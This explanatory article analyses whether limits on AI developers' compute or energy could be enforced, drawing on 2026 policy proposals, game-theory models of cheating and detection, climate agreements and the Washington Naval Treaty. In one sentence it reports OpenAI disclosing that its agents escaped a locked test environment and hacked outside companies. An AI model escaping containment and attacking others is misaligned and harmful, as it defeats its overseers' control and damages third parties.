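# Could limits on AI developers' computing power or energy be enforced like arms-control or climate agreements?

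## What a cap on AI compute or energy would be

A cap on AI compute is an upper limit on the computing work, or on the stock of computing hardware, that a company or country may devote to artificial intelligence. A cap on energy limits the electricity it may use for that purpose. Such caps are still only proposals, most of them drafted by AI researchers and campaigners. In the autumn of 2026, senior people at some of the leading companies began to argue for various kinds of common limits. The rationale is that a developer loses ground to its competitors if it slows down alone, but not if they all slow down together.

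### Chips, training runs and data centres

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large collection of numbers. Training sets these numbers. Software feeds the model text or other data, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a customer or to write code for the model's own developer. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

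Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual benchmark for comparing them. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A frontier developer needs thousands of them, wired together in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, based on figures in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of compute as a policy tool. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

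The size of a training run depends on both the number of chips and how long they run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-managed training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 20,000 chips need nearly five months to complete 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 chips need about one. A company with fewer chips can therefore do the same run by taking longer, so a limit on the size of runs does not necessarily limit the number of chips a company can use.

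Compute attracts regulators partly because it matters so much to the result. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's average prediction error falls as its developers add compute, data and size. Developers have acted on them: between 2010 and early 2023 the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months. But data, algorithms and skilled people matter too, and nobody proposes a treaty on the number of clever engineers. What sets compute apart is that a government could actually get hold of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four properties:

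- Large clusters are easy to detect, because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power.
- Whoever holds a chip can shut others out of it, if need be by pulling the plug. An algorithm, once published, is anyone's to copy. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- Chips have measurable speeds, so an inspector can add them up.
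- Very few firms make them. In early 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

Each of these has weaknesses. A satellite can find a data centre, but an image of its roof does not show what the machines inside are computing. The largest sites also hold only part of the world's AI compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that just over 60 very large AI data centres, finished or under construction, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match their combined speed), or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Counting chips can also mislead, because some are slower than others. China has about 18% of the world's AI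 chips but only about 10% of the computing power because it relies on slower models, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents.

World AI computing capacity has also multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Even a cap that only froze a company's stock of chips at today's level would therefore restrict it severely. After a year, the company would have less than a third of the computing capacity it would have had if it had kept growing with everyone else at that rate.

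### What a cap limits

A cap forbids developers from exceeding a limit, while a reporting threshold lets them exceed it if they tell the government. In October 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations. A company could use ten times that much compute as long as it reported the run. A cap at 10^26 would have forbidden that run. A cap can therefore slow development more than a threshold, but it also gives developers more reason to cheat. A developer that evades a reporting rule avoids some paperwork and scrutiny, while one that evades a cap gets a better model, which its competitors have agreed to forgo.

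"A limit on compute" can mean several things, and each leaves the company a different kind of freedom.

| What the cap limits | Unit | What the company may still do |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Total FLOP | Train any number of smaller models, and run as much inference as it likes |
| The company's stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Put all of its chips into research |
| The share of compute that goes to research | Per cent | Buy more chips, so that the same share buys more research |
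| Electricity | Megawatts, or megawatt-hours a year | Replace its chips with more efficient ones |

Much of the recent drafting concerns the share of compute that goes to research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that the US government require each frontier developer to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety work whose code and outputs it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. In November, two of the same writers used a looser limit in a worked example. In Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, an unrestricted company spends about two-thirds of its compute on improving capabilities, and a restricted one spends 20%. The figures are illustrative, but they show that even people who agree on the method can consider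 very different caps. A company could also disclose how it divides its compute without accepting any limit. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists compute allocation as one of three things it thinks the public should see.

Developers could also agree on a limit that is not based on compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor what their models do. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One problem is that pretraining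 loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Lifland and colleagues also consider letting companies use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Their ideal is a ceiling on the risk that a company creates, as estimated by outside assessors, but they concede that risk assessment is subjective and so open to abuse by a malicious or incompetent government. The closer a measure comes to the danger itself, the more judgement it takes to apply, and much of the appeal of compute is that it is a crude quantity that two hostile parties could both add up.

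### Promise, law or treaty

The lightest arrangement is a promise among companies. It would bind only those that sign, which in practice means the leading US developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), or however many of them could agree. It would not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or other Chinese developers unless they chose to join, and it would place no duty on firms that make or rent out chips.

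A national law binds everyone within the country's reach, whether or not they agree to it. US law covers developers, Nvidia, and the three companies that dominate the renting of compute outside China (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), on which most other developers depend. US export controls have also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers are subject to Chinese law, which already requires them to register their models and submit them for testing, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted. These are threshold duties, but a government that runs such a system already has some of the offices it would need for a cap.

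A treaty binds states, and each state then has to bind its own companies. The treaty would have to include the United States and China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. Controlling new supply would also require the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where firms package nearly all advanced AI chips. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could hardly sign in the ordinary way.

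Most writers expect the three to come in roughly that order. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) set out a sequence: the industry defines a slower pace, then decides how to evaluate compliance; the government then writes the result into law so that nobody defects, and eventually pursues it internationally. Lifland and colleagues would start with the law. They argue that a slowdown in the US alone would also hold back China, because Chinese companies would have less worth stealing and weaker US models to distil, which means training their own models on the US models' outputs.

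### The case for slowing and the case against

Caps came under active discussion in 2026 because the people building AI grew alarmed at how fast it was advancing. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, published an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026)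 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building its own successors. None of these statements endorsed a fixed cap on compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for speed limits but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

The main reason these people give for slowing down is to gain time for safety work. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spend it on alignment, the effort to make models reliably do what people intend. He thinks this argument did not hold in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also holds that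 efforts to control AI are short of time more than of chips, energy or money. A cap does not by itself make a company do safety research, which is why Lifland's group reserves a quarter of the compute for it.

Members of the public have other reasons for wanting a cap. In an October 2026 poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast. josefely's list of worries includes lost jobs, inequality, cyberattacks, and data centres' electricity use and carbon dioxide emissions. Different worries call for different caps. Someone worried about electricity use would want a limit on the total, whether it is used for training or inference. Someone worried about jobs may be worse off, at least at first, under a limit on the share of compute used for research, because developers would shift compute to serving customers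 who would replace workers with AI. A coalition for slowing AI could therefore split over which quantity to cap.

The simplest argument against slowing AI is that people would lose the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived only a few years later. If his forecast is right, a year's delay would mean more deaths from disease, and anyone who supports a cap has to believe that the added safety is worth it.

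The most politically powerful objection to a cap is that it gives rivals the advantage. Anthropic itself, in a paper on the year 2028, insists that democracies must lead in AI and calls compute "the most important ingredient" in frontier models. How much a slowdown would give away depends on the size of the lead. On very crude arithmetic, the US has seven times China's compute. If US developers cut the share they spend on research from two-thirds to 20% and Chinese developers kept theirs at two-thirds, US research compute would fall to about double China's. That is a thin lead to rely on, because Chinese researchers have, as the Carnegie Endowment observed, been very inventive with far less compute. Beijing has also shown no wish to slow down in step with the US. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, although Singer, in the exchange with Leicht, thinks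 Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Opponents and supporters of limits both worry about concentrated power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* collects critics' objections that compute licences would shut out new competitors, centralise power, and let large companies capture their regulator. josefely, however, counts the concentration of political control in the hands of the wealthy among the reasons to slow AI down. The effect of a cap on competition depends a good deal on its design. An absolute cap, the same for every company, constrains the largest and lets smaller ones catch up to the limit, whereas a percentage cap leaves the largest company as far ahead as before.

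### Four tests

Even if slowing AI development is wise, a cap meant to do so could fail in more than one way. Inspectors could find every violation but have their findings ignored, or a company could escape severe penalties by never joining the agreement. Any cap, whatever it limits and whoever adopts it, therefore has to pass four tests.

1. Can the parties count it? They need a unit that everyone works out in the same way and that goes on meaning the same thing as chips and algorithms improve.
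2. Can they check it? Outsiders have to be able to notice a breach while there is still time to respond, and to do so without carrying off the company's trade secrets.
3. Can anyone punish a breach? Somebody must have both the means and the will to make cheating cost more than it brings in.
4. Do the parties that matter join? Those who stay outside must be too far behind, or too short of chips, to overtake the ones who keep the limit.

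## Why a developer gains by breaking a cap that others keep

Under a cap, each developer gives up getting a better model sooner in exchange for its rivals doing the same. If the rivals keep to the cap, a developer can often do better still by breaking it. The strength of that temptation depends on how much the developer would gain, how long the breach would stay hidden, what the others could do once they found it, and how much of the added danger would fall on the cheater. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can combine these factors in a model. Nobody has measured what a real AI company would gain or lose from each choice, so the numbers in such models are illustrative, but the models are still useful for finding out which factors matter most.

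### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two equal developers have agreed to a cap, and each either keeps it or cheats without knowing what the other has done. A developer's payoff is T (the temptation) if it cheats alone, R (the reward) if both keep the cap, P (the punishment) if both cheat, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it keeps the cap alone. Each cell in the table gives the first developer's payoff.

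| | Rival keeps the cap | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the cap | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Developer cheats | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. If the rival keeps the cap, a developer gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If the rival cheats, the developer gets 1 by cheating and nothing by keeping the cap. So each cheats whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. Signing a promise beforehand makes no difference, because it changes none of the four numbers.

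If the temptation falls from 5 to 2, a developer that expects its rival to keep the cap prefers to keep it too, since 3 beats 2, and one that expects its rival to cheat still prefers to cheat. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both keeping the cap and both cheating are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The developers can settle on the better outcome, in which both keep the cap, without penalties if each has enough assurance that the other will keep it.

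Public remarks by AI executives suggest a stag hunt, but they don't settle whether the companies are in one or in a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but added that such a bargain would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. Preferring a joint pause to a joint race means only that R is greater than P, which is true in both games. In a stag hunt, R is also greater than T. To learn whether that holds here, the interviewer would have had to ask whether Hassabis would cheat if he were sure that everyone else was pausing.

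### How soon a breach must come to light

Developers under a cap would choose every month whether to keep it, so they could discipline one another. Suppose each keeps the cap until it discovers that another has broken it, then abandons it for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let δ (delta) be the weight a developer puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's, so that δ = 0.9 means a payoff of 3 next month is worth 2.7 now. Let L be the number of months before the others discover a breach.

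A developer that always keeps the cap gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets T for L months and P for ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ). Keeping the cap is at least as good when

R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L, which rearranges to δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating undetected divided by what the cheater loses on discovery. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it equals 2/4, or 0.5. With δ = 0.9, δ^L is 0.53 if detection takes six months and 0.48 if it takes seven. So the threat deters cheating only if the others can find a breach within six months.

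That deadline depends heavily on the inputs. If cheating yields 9 a month instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and the others have two months. If cheating still yields 5 but δ is 0.99, they have 68. δ covers both a developer's impatience and the chance that the contest will be over before a payoff arrives. As a measure of impatience alone, 0.9 a month would seem far too low for an ordinary business, since it values a payoff a year away at 28% of its worth today. But a perfectly patient developer that sees a one-in-ten chance each month of somebody winning outright will also behave as though δ were 0.9.

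The rule also works only if the parties' dealings have no known end date. If everyone knows which month is the last, nobody can be punished later for cheating in it. Since everyone will then cheat in the last month anyway, cheating in the month before brings no extra penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives this standard result for any prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed, known number of times. The result is a reason not to give a cap a firm expiry date, unless the parties have other dealings that will outlast the cap.

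The grim trigger also hurts the developers who carry it out. They fall from 3 to 1 along with the cheater, and all of them would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again. A cheater that foresees this has less to fear. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, an article on environmental treaties, the economist Scott Barrett objects that the "folk theorems" of game theory assume the parties cannot renegotiate, when real parties do. These theorems hold that patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain almost any degree of cooperation. If the players can renegotiate, the usual result fails for three or more of them, and there may be no way to sustain full cooperation.

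### A lead that rivals cannot win back

In the formula, a cheater drops to P as soon as the others find it out. That presumes it keeps nothing of value from its months of cheating, and in AI it may keep a great deal. Call V the cheater's monthly payoff after discovery. The condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − V).

With V = 1, as before, the others have six months to detect cheating. With V = 2, they have three. With V = 3, which equals the reward for keeping the cap, the right-hand side reaches 1, and because δ is below 1, any delay in detection is too long. In general, punishment deters cheating only if it leaves the cheater worse off than keeping the cap would have.

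A decisive lead is one that rivals cannot overcome or resist. If a few months of cheating would produce one, the threat to resume racing would not deter a cheater, because rivals would resume too late to catch up. They would have to find the breach before the lead became decisive, or be able to take the lead away, for instance by sabotaging the cheater's data centres.

Dean and Larsen's illustrative limit would let a company use 20% of its compute for capabilities research. If progress were proportional to research compute, a company that secretly went back to using two-thirds would do in six months what took its rivals twenty. Rivals who kept to the cap would then need another fourteen months to reach the same point. Progress probably grows more slowly than compute, since tripling a research budget rarely triples discoveries. But a better model may itself do research, which would help the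 company extend its lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against arms control for AI because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can stand in for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. His 2024 warning is quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and its enemy can fire back. On Ash's account, building a superintelligent system and using it are the same act, and a rival that has honoured the ban has no means of retaliating. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, says the winner would gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance" and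 the runner-up could be annihilated if war came, though its writers regard the race as a mistake.

These are conjectures about a technology that does not yet exist, and nobody can say how many months' lead would be enough. Abraham and colleagues note that a laggard might even benefit by learning from the first mover's work. But even a lead that isn't decisive can weaken a cap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. Firms that pace themselves also advance at speed g. A firm that secretly races at full speed for L months gains L × (1 − g) on its rival. If safety advances at half the top speed and discovery takes six months, the cheater ends up three months ahead. Its rival then races too, but since both are now at full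 speed, the gap never closes, and the cheater earns higher profits until disaster strikes. For moderate levels of risk, pacing can survive only if cheating is detected within a certain time. If detection takes longer, each firm does better to cheat.

In Abraham and colleagues' second model, two countries invest in rounds, collecting ordinary returns until one of them reaches AGI and the game ends. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, the ordinary returns matter more than the prize for being first. Both countries can then be kept cautious by a grim trigger, the threat to rush permanently if the other does, as long as caution leaves both better off than a joint rush. When AGI seems close, the prize matters more. The fewest people see a need for a cap while AGI is distant, but that is when a cap is easiest to keep.

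### Six developers, three of them free-riding

An agreement with more than two parties has a different weakness, which is that a developer may not need to cheat because it can refuse to join or can leave. Countries can do the same with treaties, since no authority can force them to join or stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked which agreements can survive under those terms. They must have both *internal stability*, where no member would do better by leaving, and *external stability*, where no outsider would do better by joining.

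Suppose there are six developers, and each one's restraint is worth 1 to every developer, including itself, because it makes a disaster less likely. A developer gives up 2.5 by restraining itself. No developer would do this alone, since it would gain only 1 in return. Members of an agreement, however, decide together and restrain themselves if the group gains more than it gives up.

| Number that restrain | Payoff to each that restrains | Payoff to each that does not |
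|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | none left outside |

If all six developers restrain themselves, each gets 3.5. But a developer that leaves gets 5, because the other five still find restraint worthwhile, so it leaves. For the same reason, another leaves when five remain, and another when four remain. The departures stop at three. If one of those three left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop too, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join the three either, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. So three developers restrain themselves and get 0.5 each, while three free-ride and get 3 each. Together they get 10.5, half of the 21 they would get from full cooperation. The model doesn't determine which three restrain themselves, and every developer would prefer to free-ride.

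The stable number depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit, so with sixty developers and the same payoffs, it would still be three. This is why Barrett finds that such agreements do little when many countries share a problem. If the cost of restraint rises to 5.5, all six developers join, because the agreement is worthless with even one missing, but each gains only 0.5. If the cost falls to 1.5, full cooperation would bring each developer 4.5, yet only two restrain themselves. Barrett's general result, which he calls depressing, is that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the gains from it are largest. His explanation is that protecting large gains takes stiff penalties, which also hurt those who impose them, so the threat to use them is hard to believe.

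Some economists use a more hopeful idea of stability, which Chander and Tulkens (2006) discuss alongside Barrett's in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*. The two differ in what a member expects to happen after it leaves. In Barrett's model, it expects the others to keep whatever agreement still suits them. On the more hopeful view, it expects the whole agreement to dissolve. If the six developers believed that, none would leave, because a developer that left would get nothing instead of 3.5. But once one had left, the other five would get 2.5 each by carrying on and nothing by dissolving. A shrewd developer would therefore bet that they would carry on, since dissolving the agreement to punish it would mean giving up their own gains.

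"Self-enforcing" is also a slightly misleading name, as *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) points out. The term means that membership is stable, and most of this literature assumes that members comply. Barrett's reply, in effect, is that a punishment big enough to stop countries leaving will also stop them cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. That works only if the other members can see cheating as easily as they can see a withdrawal. A country gives notice when it leaves a treaty, but a company doesn't when it runs an extra cluster at night, so preventing withdrawal and preventing cheating remain separate problems for AI.

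### Races in which developers cut safety

Developers face competitive pressure even without a cap, and a cap is meant to relieve it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of that pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning with a safe AI is worth 1 to a team, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

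When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all of them face the same tradeoff. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is the degree of rivalry. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n with n teams. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More rivalry and more teams both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because cutting safety then makes less difference to who wins.

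The surprise in the model concerns information. With μ = 2, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A race between developers is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. By this reasoning, the race would become more dangerous if developers opened their laboratories to one another.

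Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about transparency. They find that the sooner rivals can observe each other's internal progress, the easier pacing is to sustain. The results differ because each team in Armstrong's race moves only once, so it can use what it learns about a rival only to compete, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model move continually and can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. A cap would be a repeated arrangement, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result, but Armstrong's warning still applies. Knowing that a rival is within its limit helps a company stay within its own, but learning that the rival is two weeks from overtaking it may push the company to break the cap. An inspectorate might therefore do best to report little more than whether each company has complied.

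Better monitoring can discourage compliance. In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart. They find that when firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay, each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes waiting for confirmation more attractive. If the firms half trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though a large enough improvement restores it. If trust is low, meaning that each firm thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop whatever happens, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.

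*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. A cap on resources such as computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but could make it either safer or more dangerous.

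### If the cheater expects to be harmed

A developer has less to gain from secretly training a more powerful model if it may lose control of the model, because it would then suffer with everyone else. Abraham and colleagues give a test for when this risk is enough to deter a country from rushing alone. Let A be the payoff from reaching AGI first, B the payoff from coming second, and c the cost to both countries if either rushes. Two countries that behave alike have an even chance of being first, but if only one rushes, the cautious one's chance falls to x. Rushing alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) before the shared cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c and a stag hunt if it does not. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 would put them in a stag hunt. Even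 then, each would rush if it expected the other to, because it would bear the shared cost either way.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the same idea in terms of probability. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, building a superintelligence alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1, 10% for k = 9 and 1% for k = 99. Since Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, the post concludes that a mutual halt is feasible by the developers' own estimates, and that the hard part is verification. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly describes the race between states as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

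That argument is about whether to build a superintelligence at all. A cap is milder because it lets developers continue their work, so a breach adds to a risk that already exists. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9. If two developers keep the cap, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 5% chance of disaster. If one cheats, its chance of winning rises to 75%. Cheating is then the better choice unless it pushes the chance of disaster above 10%, so a developer would be deterred only if it believed that its own breach would at least double the danger. An executive could easily put the overall risk at 10% and still sincerely believe that giving his own company 20% more compute would add almost nothing to it, because he trusts the company to be careful.

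The gain from breaking a cap also depends on who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, where a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. By the paper's formulas, in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, two evenly matched states would each pause if the other did, provided losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while the other raced only if losing control were nearly nine times as bad. Between those two values the contest is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching what the other does. The result changes if one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of contests in which both race or both pause. When losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the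 leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Racing against a leader that has paused raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to about 38%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who trailed in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had done before. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the pattern suggests watching the companies in third and fourth place at least as closely as the leader. It is also a reason to prefer an absolute cap, which lets those companies catch up, to a percentage cap.

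Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and the 2023 US executive order as signs that states are coming to see loss of control as more costly. These show that worry has spread, but they are weaker evidence that governments will act on it, since the executive order has been revoked. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, also finds that adding cumulative risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a higher cost of ruin widens the range of conditions in which players deploy a system even though doing so is harmful on balance. The prospect of disaster gives a player little reason to hold back if it expects its rival to deploy, because it would suffer the rival's disaster either way. The model assumes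 two identical players and safety knowledge that accumulates at a fixed rate, and richer assumptions might weaken the result.

Of the two patterns in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing, only racing lasts when risk is low. When risk is high, pacing lasts even if detection is slow. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and one firm cannot shift the pair from racing to pacing by slowing down first. In one of their worked cases, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing towards an outcome that both consider worse.

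### Why climate is a different temptation

Barrett's theory, built for problems such as climate change, applies only partly to AI. A country that burns more coal than it promised saves the cost of cleaner power and bears only a small share of the warming it causes, which spreads over the whole world. It gains little from other countries keeping their promises, apart from the cooler climate they all share. A developer that exceeds a compute cap, by contrast, gains because the others have held back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival advances, even if its own systems get no worse.

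In a version of the six-developer example with rivalry, the earlier payoffs still apply, but each developer outside the agreement also takes 3 from each one inside by winning over its customers and staff. Six members still get 3.5 each. If one leaves, the remaining five each get 5 − 2.5 − 3, or −0.5, so they abandon the agreement. Each developer expects this, so none leaves. The group of three that was stable before no longer works, since each member would lose 8.5. The agreement has become a stag hunt, in which either all six developers join or none do.

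An AI agreement would therefore be harder to sustain than a climate agreement in one respect and easier in two others. Aschenbrenner, pointing to the record of climate treaties, calls climate "a dramatically easier problem", and in one respect he is right. A partial climate agreement does some good, whereas a partial AI agreement among close rivals may leave its members worse off than none, so a single capable outsider can bring it down. But climate negotiators need nearly 200 countries, while there are only a few leading AI developers. Close rivalry also removes the free-riding that stops Barrett's coalitions from growing, because a developer that leaves openly ends the agreement and loses its benefits.

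If a developer instead leaves secretly, the other five keep restraining themselves. The cheater gets the 5 that their restraint is worth and takes 3 from each of them, for a total of 20, compared with 3.5 for keeping its word. With a payoff of 0 once the agreement collapses and the same δ of 0.9, the right-hand side of the detection condition is 0.825. The others therefore have to find the breach within one month.

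## How arms-control treaties enforced numerical limits

Since 1922, rival states have several times accepted numerical limits on their most important weapons, even though each might have gained by secretly exceeding them. None of these treaties created a body that could force a great power to comply, so the parties had to find something they could count, check it, and respond to breaches themselves. Most of the limits roughly held while they were in force, which is better than a pure prisoner's dilemma would predict. They usually ended because a party left or let them lapse.

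### Battleships by the ton

Battleships are the closest parallel in arms-control history to large AI data centres, because they were huge industrial products that few countries could afford and each navy judged its own against its rivals'. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

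| Total tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty set capital-ship totals in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Apart from a few named exceptions, the powers abandoned their building programmes and could start new capital ships only to replace old ones. To limit leakage, the treaty barred parties from selling or giving warships to another navy, and barred their shipyards from building oversized ships for countries outside the treaty.

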